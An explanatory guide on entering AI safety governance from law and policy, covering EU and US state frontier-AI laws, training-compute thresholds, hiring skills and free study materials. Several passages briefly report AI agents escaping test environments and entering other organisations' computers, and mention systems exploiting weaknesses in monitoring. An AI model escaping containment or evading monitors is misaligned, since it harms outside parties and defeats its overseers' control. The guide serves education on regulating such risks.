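# Learning AI safety from law, policy and other non-technical fields: the training routes and how well they work

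## AI safety work open to people without a technical background

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it is technical research into how models behave and how to make them more reliable. But people also need to debate and write the rules for AI companies, check whether the companies follow them, and run the organisations that do all this work. People trained in law, policy, economics, diplomacy or journalism can do these jobs without knowing how to build a model. Most of these jobs are in AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions, standards and company decisions that steer how people develop and use AI.

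AI governance and AI safety overlap only in part. Governance includes copyright policy for training data, which has little to do with preventing catastrophe, and some safety work, such as experiments on whether a model deceives its testers, involves no law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale harms that both fields address: cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Most of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

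### Telling the courses apart

Someone looking for a course in AI governance can easily end up studying a different subject. Corporate AI governance courses cover an organisation's internal rules and legal compliance for the AI it builds or uses. Courses on AI tools for lawyers are narrower still, and teach them to use chatbots without breaching confidentiality or professional ethics. Both kinds of training are useful to an employer, but they don't prepare people to prevent large-scale harm.

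These courses differ in whose conduct they aim to change. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, a free 40-hour online course, focuses on AI developers and governments, and its course page rules out corporate compliance and internal AI-use policies as topics. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Responsible AI for Public Sector Legal Professionals*, a free video series for American government lawyers, focuses on the lawyers and their offices instead. Its first course (an hour and three quarters) covers lawyers' everyday uses of generative AI, with their risks and ethics. Its second (one hour) covers acceptable-use policies and data handling in their offices, which is effectively corporate governance, although the employer is a public body.

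### What recent laws require

Until recently a lawyer interested in AI safety worked mostly on proposals. Now there are statutes with deadlines.

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, which are listed in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties, which are listed in Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 55*. They must run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks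 they find and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests assumed a provider had already worked out whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Commission's Code of Practice or found another way to comply. In early November the Office sent further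 questions to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' computers. The commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

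Illinois has gone further than other American states on one point. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain, it is the first state law to make large AI developers pay for an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, to give the law its full name, defines a frontier model by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

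- From 1 January 2027 they need a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois.
- From 1 January 2028 they must publish, and keep to, a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident that involves weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model evading control.
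- From the same date they must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company and with access to people who understand frontier model safety.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also creates work for state officials, who must build the reporting channel, review the incident reports and, from 2029, send the legislature and the governor a yearly report.

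California's frontier AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is uncertain how long the state rules will keep their present form, because a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. The debate is worth following for anyone who plans to specialise in a single state's statute.

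### Four kinds of work

The jobs fall into four groups: legal and policy research; work in government and at regulators; legal practice, including in-house counsel; and advocacy and running organisations.

Legal and policy research starts from questions that statutes leave open. One is whether the AI Act applied when those agents escaped. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore tend to think the incidents fall outside it, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, while a Commission official has argued that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A researcher would work through the text, test both readings and write a memo that an official or a court could use.

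Another common task is comparing laws. John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. This work depends on reading the laws themselves, because news reports can get details wrong. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* gives the property-damage threshold in the Illinois law as $1 million, but the correct figure is $1 billion.

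People in government or regulatory posts typically read a company's answers, decide what is missing and draft the next round of questions. Officials also write the forms needed to carry out a law. The AI Office has drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk AI must complete, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer its AI law, the law firm Davis Polk notes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

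Lawyers in private practice and in-house counsel advise companies affected by the same rules. Inside a frontier developer, counsel might have three days to decide whether a strange event in a test run meets the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, and then to write the report. Counsel also has to justify each redaction in the published audit. Lawyers outside the developers do more ordinary work. The Illinois duties bind only a few very large companies, but Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects them to change vendor contracts, procurement checks and incident planning for businesses that buy AI. Corporate and frontier AI governance do overlap here, so a commercial lawyer may encounter safety rules without changing jobs.

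Advocates try to change the rules or defend them. Alan Butler, a litigator who now heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, has answered each federal attempt to override state AI laws with a public statement, an article or a formal comment to the relevant agency. In Europe, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement of the AI Act, including fines and removal from the market, and for staff who can verify companies' statements about themselves. The AI and technology industry also employs advocates. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December, Butler argued for a federal law built on the strongest state protections, while the head of a technology trade association warned that conflicting state rules burden small firms most.

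Organisations that do research or advocacy also need people to run them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of hiring needs, separates operations (contracts, payroll, recruitment) from fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into the field through, for example, fellowships and career advice. Zurek writes that organisations can often hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, whereas programme managers usually need to know it already. That makes a nonprofit's legal post one of the easier ways in for a practising lawyer. Zurek also claims that almost no pool of experienced fieldbuilders exists outside AI safety. Readers objected, pointing to environmental, labour and religious movements with decades of practice in organising people. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard for an employer to find. The readers' argument is stronger, because large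 membership organisations are not hard to find. The more plausible obstacle is that their staff would still have to learn about AI safety.

### The skills these jobs call for

Zurek draws eight groups of skills from five earlier posts on governance roles. She does not assign them to jobs, but the tasks above suggest where each matters most. Advocates and people who run organisations share a group above, but they need different skills, so the table names them separately where the difference is relevant.

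| Skill | What it involves | Work that leans on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Political institutions | Knowing what each agency does, how regulation works and how to get through a bureaucracy | Government posts; advocacy |
| Social skills | Building relationships across party lines, working with people who disagree | Advocacy; running organisations |
| Communication | Writing memos and reports, explaining technical matters to lay readers | Every kind of work |
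| Strategy | Political timing, accepting partial wins, judging a policy's net value | Advocacy; policy research |
| Technical and policy background combined | Applying knowledge of evaluations, information security or technical standards to policy | Regulators; in-house counsel; research |
| Domain expertise | Deep knowledge of one area, such as AI hardware or the Chinese AI industry | Policy research; specialist government posts |
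| Careful reasoning | Weighing evidence, handling statistics and uncertainty | Research; regulators who check company claims |
| Execution | Working alone under pressure, meeting deadlines, managing a plan | Legal practice; running organisations |

No single job needs all eight skills. A litigator probably already has communication and execution skills but lacks the technical background. A career diplomat may have much the same gap, but be strong in social skills and knowledge of institutions. Several of the skills are hard to learn from books, so employers often expect an internship in a government institution.

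Location and formal requirements can exclude people who have the right skills. People who work on American policy usually have to live in Washington at least part of the time, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels. Some public-sector jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

The list is a reasonable guide to what people in the field mention, but weaker evidence of what gets someone hired. Zurek had been around AI safety for four months when she published it, and she says she is least sure of the governance part of her review. The fullest public account of governance hiring she found dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished data she saw suggest shortages of people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge and of experienced political operators.

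### How the routes arose and who pays

Many of the training routes go back to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers can do the most good. Reading groups linked to the movement discussed the risks of advanced AI. Courses with fixed timetables and discussion leaders came next, then fellowships for people who wanted to do research under a mentor. Reading groups continue at universities, where student groups attract many newcomers. Kairos, a small organisation that had three employees until spring 2026, supports those student groups.

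Several organisations offer career advice to experienced professionals, but Zurek finds nothing for them on the scale of the student groups that reach people in their early twenties. She counts 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy, but the fellowships developed around research, so a good administrator may find few programmes to apply to.

Philanthropy pays for much of this work. By Zurek's estimate, well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety probably comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It excludes whole categories of project, and promising programmes in those categories can struggle to find money elsewhere. Its influence on policy is disputed. Grantmakers are also scarce, and Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. Funding may grow, as Anthropic registered for a stock market listing in November 2026, and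 Zurek had predicted that a listing would bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage.

As a result, many of the routes take learners' time but little money. Law-school teaching is the main exception, since students normally pay tuition.

| Route | Length | Cost to the participant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study | Open-ended | Mostly free | Notes or a published piece of writing |
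| Online communities and local groups | Open-ended, often an evening at a time | Usually free | Contacts, feedback, news of openings |
| Short cohort course | About 40 hours over six days or six weeks at BlueDot | Free at BlueDot | Written exercises and a plan for next steps |
| Law-school or professional legal training | From an hour of video to a full term | Tuition for students; some professional courses are free | Academic credit, a paper or professional training credit |
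| Research fellowship | Fixed term, usually months | None; the fellowship pays the participant | A research project and a mentor who can vouch for it |
| Placement in government or a policy organisation | Fixed term, usually months or longer | None; an outside body often pays the salary | Work experience inside an institution |

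## How much technical knowledge law and policy work requires

Most of the jobs described above require enough understanding of AI models to question a developer's documents and to notice when a technical detail decides a legal point. They don't require programming or the ability to do technical research, though lawyers and officials who consider AI safety often worry that they would have to learn to program first.

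DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, wrote that most policymakers lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a new AI technology is safe, and so have to depend on experts. They reviewed laws, standards and guidelines and did not test policymakers, so this is an opinion, although a common one. Officials depend on experts in many other fields too. Frontier AI is harder because many of the people who know a model best work for the company that built it, so an official who can't ask a good follow-up question has to rely on what the company says.

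### What a non-specialist needs to follow

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer's software shows the model huge amounts of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of selected examples. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Other companies may later modify the model.

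Each of these steps can change what the model does, so a lawyer needs to know which version a document describes. In its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission treats whatever the provider develops from a model after the main pre-training run starts as the same model rather than a new one. The provider therefore has to keep the model's documentation up to date after release.

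Reading an evaluation report critically takes some skepticism and a little arithmetic, but no coding. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous hacking task in all 20 attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in more than a third of such tests (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a criminal who made 50 attempts with it would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. The reader should also ask whether the testers used the released version, whether its safeguards were switched on, what tools the model had, and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

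Lawyers are more familiar with legal definitions, but applying them still requires technical facts. The engrossed version of Illinois's *SB0315* (the text as one chamber passed it) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The European Commission gives examples of how such a test can exclude a large model. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations meets both criteria, but it isn't general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well.

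### A worked example: estimating training compute

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For many large language models, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

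The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, using the total parameter count in the formula gives too high a figure.

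Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters, which a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An official can check the result with a second method that the Commission lets providers use, which multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' top speed, and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company reported that total but said it had used 1,000 chips for a month, an official would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

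The token count is easy to get wrong. One model in the Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on a text of 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so the figure for the formula is about 10 trillion tokens. That gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the Commission's 10²³ mark for general-purpose models. Somebody who used 61 billion would get an estimate more than a hundred times too low and conclude that the model fell outside the rules.

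The example model can be compared with the legal thresholds. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as California's and New York's.

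| Threshold | Legal effect of passing it | Example model (3.6 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³, European Commission guidelines | The Commission will probably treat the model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text | Passes |
| 10²⁵, EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider may try to rebut this | Passes, at 3.6 times the threshold |
| 10²⁶, California, New York and Illinois | The model counts as a frontier model under state law | Falls short, at 36 percent of the threshold |

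So the same model would probably fall under the EU's heavier duties but outside all three state laws, even if the estimate were slightly wrong. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, which for the example model means a true figure between roughly 2.5 and 4.7 × 10²⁵.

### What the number leaves undecided

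Before anyone can apply a compute threshold, they have to agree on which computation to count. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning and generating private training data with another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. Safety testing and failed experiments don't count.

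The most important exclusion concerns distillation, which means training a model to imitate another, usually larger, one. The provider may leave out the compute used to train the original model, so a distilled model can be more capable than its official compute figure suggests.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The example model's developer could bring it under the California law by using another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it, nearly twice as many as the original training took.

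When a different company modifies the model, the European Commission normally treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if its changes took more than a third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that knows less about the original model may therefore become responsible for the modified one after using less compute.

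Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either figure. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of 1.2 × 10²⁵. Yet even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The one-third rule is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that removing the refusals meets that test, however little compute it takes.

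American law may treat the same modification differently. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The second company stays under the EU's one-third mark. But the Illinois count includes both the original training and later material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the result looks like a frontier model. Its developer is less clear, because the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model, and the second company performed less than a fifth of the operations.

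Compute is also a weak guide to what a particular model can do. The European Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy" for capability. Model size alone is no better. In the Commission's list of small models, developers used more compute to train a model with 600 million parameters than one with 3.8 billion, because they trained the smaller model on far more text.

Under the AI Act, evidence about a model can override the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for example by submitting benchmark results. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards to avoid the classification, because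 the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The standard also changes over time, since a model that once matched the most advanced ones may no longer do so as they improve.

The state threshold works differently because it is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below 10²⁶ is outside the law however dangerous it proves to be. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

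The European threshold has the opposite problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the 10²⁵ threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and says on its web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that the figure is under review. People who learn these numbers for a job will probably need to check them again.

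### The dispute over technical depth

People who hire for AI safety disagree about whether this level of knowledge is enough. Part of the argument took place in a 2025 online discussion, which began with a complaint that the field's training programmes mainly serve researchers. Participants compared two hypothetical candidates for a senior post managing people, a researcher who had become a research manager and a technology company manager with a business degree.

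A manager with long hiring experience preferred the researcher. The manager had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but did not believe the business graduate could be taught enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. The mathematician argued that organisations can teach leadership on the job by giving people increasing responsibility and feedback, but that technical skill takes years of study and many adults find mathematics distressing. The mathematician had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out.

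These are serious observations from people who have tried it, but they support a narrower conclusion than the two drew. The imaginary manager had to choose between technical research projects, which does take deep technical judgement. A lawyer deciding whether an event is reportable under the Illinois Act has to understand the event, but can ask an engineer to explain it. The failed course is a single case, and we don't know how long it was or how many people took it. The mathematician also pointed out that about 90 percent of people have no mathematics A-level, the British exam usually taken at 18, but that is weak evidence of what they could learn with a good reason to. The compute estimate above needs only multiplication and powers of ten, which most people meet well before 18.

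Some employers and educators have the opposite complaint: many technically strong candidates don't understand institutions. A candidate may know how to test a model but not which agency could act on the result or when a legislature will be open to a proposal. There is also little evidence for this complaint. The participants cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who put leadership, policy expertise and media engagement among the most valuable skills to recruit for. The survey doesn't show whether researchers could learn those skills at work. The unpublished hiring data that Zurek saw point to a shortage of people with both kinds of knowledge, which is consistent with either complaint.

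To settle how much technical knowledge policy work requires, an organisation would have to hire some lawyers and some engineers for similar policy posts, train each group in what it lacked, and have supervisors who didn't know their backgrounds judge the work a year later. Neither side has offered such a comparison. Until someone does, the decisions a job involves are the best guide to how much technical study it requires. Choosing which safety research to fund, or writing technical standards, is likely to require a long period of study. For most legal and policy posts, the first few months are probably better spent learning how developers train and test models, and how agencies work, than learning to program.

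### What is known about teaching it

Universities have mostly taught technical knowledge separately from law and policy. In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) criticise an arrangement that earlier researchers called "Build, Assess, Govern". Engineering students learn to build systems, social science students study their effects, and law students learn the rules, with little contact between them. The criticism applies to both sides of the hiring dispute, since this system would produce both engineers who don't know the law and lawyers who don't know the technology.

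They propose a semester course that combines the subjects, with projects, case studies and contributions from people outside the university. Its technical part covers the main types of machine learning, the design of neural networks and the stages of a system's life, from choosing a goal to monitoring the finished product. The course then sorts failures by where they arise:

- The data misrepresent the world.
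- The developer specified the wrong goal.
- The system doesn't carry over what it learned to new situations.
- People misuse the system or misunderstand it.
- Oversight fails, for instance because the system exploits a weakness in the monitoring.

This scheme is useful for a lawyer because each kind of failure calls for a different question to the developer. Other parts of the technical material, such as older rule-based systems and image recognition, are less relevant to frontier AI safety, and a student with little time could skip them. The larger problem is that Weuts and colleagues derive the course from published literature, and they concede that the field lacks robust evidence about which teaching methods work. Their case for combining the subjects is plausible, but law schools don't yet have results that prove it.

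*Learning AI Without a STEM Background* (Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) describes Data Crossings, a year-long American programme, funded by the National Science Foundation, for people without training in science or technology. The programme admitted 19 of 201 applicants: 12 undergraduates and 7 adults, some of them working professionals. It excluded people with formal computing training. Participants take an introductory course that requires no coding, practise on real data sets, complete a team project, and finish with an internship or similar work experience. Each team mixes undergraduates with at least one older participant.

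The researchers analysed the application essays and surveyed participants on entry and during the programme about how confident they felt with AI, how relevant they found it, and how comfortable they were reasoning about its ethics. Instructors also reported on how participants were doing. In the essays, 68 percent of applicants mentioned responsible use of AI as a motive, and 61 percent mentioned access for people from outside science and technology. Participants began with low to moderate confidence in using AI, and most reported more within a month. The researchers reported an average gain of 0.90 on a five-point scale.

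The 0.90 figure is doubtful because the average behind it almost certainly includes a mislabelled total. The researchers' table groups people by their starting confidence, from 1 to 5, and gives the percentage of each group that later chose each answer. The percentages for the groups that started at 1 to 4 fit 18 people in total. The percentages in the row for people who started at 5 also require 18 people, and they exactly match the combined results of the other four rows. The researchers read this row as a group of very confident people who had become more realistic, and included it in their average. They also weighted every row equally, regardless of how many people it contained. Recalculating from the 18 people gives a gain of about 1.1 points, so the error probably made the programme look slightly worse than it was.

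Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of what people learned. Participants reported how confident they felt about using AI technology, and people can become more confident without becoming more competent. The study had no comparison group, and the programme chose its participants partly for their motivation. The abstract reports "significant gains", although Kuskova and colleagues only described the survey data and state in the text that full learning outcomes are not yet available. The study does suggest that non-technical people want this kind of teaching and feel better about the subject after a month of it. Having participants estimate training compute or find the flaw in an evaluation report would be a better test of their readiness for policy work.

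### A self-test

A lawyer or official ready for this work should be able to answer the following questions with a calculator and the legal texts.

1. A developer trains a dense language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Which of the thresholds above does it pass?
2. The developer plans to spend another 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning. What changes under EU law?
3. Another company then modifies the finished model, using 10²⁴ FLOP. Does it become a provider in the EU?
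4. A provider asks the Commission not to classify its model as a systemic risk, because it has added strong safeguards. Will that work?
5. An evaluation report states that a model failed a dangerous task in all ten attempts. How reassuring is this?
6. A company says that its model can't cause a catastrophe, because it falls below California's threshold. What is wrong with the argument?

Answers:

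1. The estimate is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model passes the 10²³ mark for a general-purpose model, but not the EU's systemic risk threshold or the state thresholds.
2. The total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵, so the law will presume systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows that the model will cross the line.
3. Probably not, because a third of the original compute is 3.6 × 10²⁴. The answer could change if the modification significantly altered the model's capabilities or risks.
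4. No. The safeguards can count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk, but they don't remove the classification.
5. Not very. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 18. The reader also needs to know which version the testers used, with what tools and safeguards, and how hard they tried.
6. The threshold decides only whether the law applies. The legislature itself recognised that models behind the frontier may become dangerous.

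## Self-study and online communities

A lawyer or official can learn enough to pass the self-test above by studying alone, almost for free. The reading is easy to find. Deciding what to leave out is harder, and so is judging their own work when nobody sets a deadline or marks it.

### Studying alone, in order

The first step is to choose a target job, because it determines what to read. Someone who wants to join the AI Office needs to read the AI Act and the Commission's guidelines, while someone who hopes to work for an Illinois legislator can leave most of that for later. Reading ten current job adverts is a good way to start. According to *Jobs*, a board on the directory site AISafety.com, many roles don't require technical skills, and its 2026 listings included an entry-level policy post in Washington.

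The second step is to read one broad introduction. Complete beginners can take a free 90-minute course from BlueDot Impact before they start a textbook.

After that, the learner should take up a single legal or policy question, narrower than "How should states regulate AI?" For example, the gap in the Illinois Act described earlier raises the question of which company counts as the developer if one trains a model and another modifies it past 10²⁶ operations. A short memo can answer that, and writing it will show the learner what they haven't understood. Finally, someone who knows the work should criticise the memo. Officials should check their employer's rules before publishing anything, but they can usually show a draft to a few people privately.

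In 2026, a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights wrote an introduction to the field for other lawyers. The barrister described two early problems, the amount of information and the difficulty of telling what matters from noise, and sorts this information into technology (chips, data and code), tools (models and the products built on them), effects on society, and safety. Much of the fatigue among the barrister's colleagues came from the constant stream of new apps, nearly all of which someone preparing for safety work can ignore.

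### The main free materials

Two free textbooks could serve as the broad introduction. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats safety as a problem for society as well as for engineers, and draws on economics and safety engineering. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) goes further into technical subjects. It has whole chapters on evaluations and on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), which Hendrycks covers in a single subsection, as the Atlas team notes in its appeal for donations (Manifund, *AI Safety Atlas*).

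Policy readers don't need to read all of either book. The Atlas runs to more than 600 pages, and in an earlier plan on Manifund its team intended only the introductory and governance chapters for general readers. The chapter on evaluations is also worth reading for anyone planning to work at a regulator, since regulators have to read test reports. For work on legislation or treaties, Hendrycks's chapters on catastrophic risks, collective action problems and governance are probably the better choice.

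Textbooks also simplify the research they cover. Alejandro Acelas, who commented on the Atlas appeal, liked a talk on the textbook's risk chapter but thought it left out important qualifications to two biology studies. The speaker said language models had instructed students in how to order a deadly pathogen, but did not mention that the models' plans contained critical errors. Reading the original study before putting a dramatic result in a memo can catch such omissions.

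The best-known free career guides come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. Its *AI policy in the US government* describes the drawbacks of these jobs: long hours, low job security, and posts that depend on which party holds power. It also warns that the jobs carry a higher risk of accidentally doing harm than most other governance work, and that officials may never learn whether a policy they helped to pass was beneficial. Other guides are older. The site's *Topic archive* shows that its general review of AI governance careers was last updated in 2024, and an article on US AI policy in 2023, before any of the three state laws existed. *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, also from 80,000 Hours, offers 57 resources, far more than anyone can use in a few months.

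Newcomers can keep up with events by reading the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which comes out every two weeks and is meant for readers without a technical background.

| Material | Scope | Date | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook by Hendrycks | Eight chapters, from how AI works to ethics and governance | 2024; a library copy dated 2025 is not a new edition | Malicious use, an AI race, failures inside organisations, rogue AI |
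| Atlas by Grey and colleagues | Nine chapters, about half of them on technical problems | 2024; the team sought money in 2025 to update it | Misuse, misalignment (AI systems failing in unintended ways), systemic risks |
| Career guides from 80,000 Hours | Choosing a career, fit, entry requirements | Varies by guide, so check each one | AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power |
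| Newsletter from the Center for AI Safety | Current events | Every two weeks | Recent issues: cyberattacks, escaped models |

The way a source categorizes AI risks affects what its readers will think a law should do. Hendrycks treats the AI race as a separate risk, whereas Grey and colleagues treat competition as a pressure that makes every other risk worse. 80,000 Hours puts extreme concentration of power near the top of its list, but the Illinois Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. A lawyer who has read only the statute could miss that risk, while people who rely on the career guides alone could overestimate what the law covers.

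### How quickly a syllabus ages

*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* is a participant's copy of an eight-week reading list. The core reading takes just under 12 hours, and 31 of the 40 required entries date from 2022 or 2023. Because the list was so current, much of it became outdated. A listing for a self-paced course from BlueDot Impact has the same eight weekly topics, so a newcomer who found the listing could start on a 2023 syllabus without realizing it.

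Two newer documents can replace many of the old overviews. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains what companies that sign the EU's code must do, including writing a safety framework before they release a model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of an international meeting in May 2026 and updates the previous year's edition to cover autonomous agents and growing misuse.

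| Reading on the 2023 list | What has changed | What to read instead |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and a primer on safety standards (2023) | The EU and three American states have turned proposals into duties | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, the Illinois Act, and the overview of the Code |
| *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) | Some of the ideas, such as incident reporting, are now state law | Bailey's comparison of the three state laws |
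| An article on agents like Auto-GPT (2023) | Agents have escaped from tests and entered other organisations' computers | Issues 78 and 79 of the newsletter |
| *The State of AI in various countries* (2023) | The US and China have begun a dialogue on AI, and six companies have signed a White House accord | Issues 82 and 83 of the newsletter |
| *The need for work on Technical AI Alignment* (2022) | Research priorities now take account of widely used agents | The Singapore Consensus |
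| *Career Resources on U.S. AI Policy* (2022) | New laws have created new jobs | Current job adverts and the 80,000 Hours guide to US government work |

Explanations of how things work have lasted better. The list's two 2017 videos on neural networks are still good introductions, as is the article on specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers didn't want. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on using computing power to verify compliance with rules about training may even be more relevant now that governments are talking to each other.

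The textbooks can also go out of date. The Atlas team planned to cover President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the team acknowledges that its content could become outdated faster than it can make updates by hand. Readers can still use the chapters that explain a mechanism or an argument, but should check every statement about current law against the statute.

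### What online communities provide

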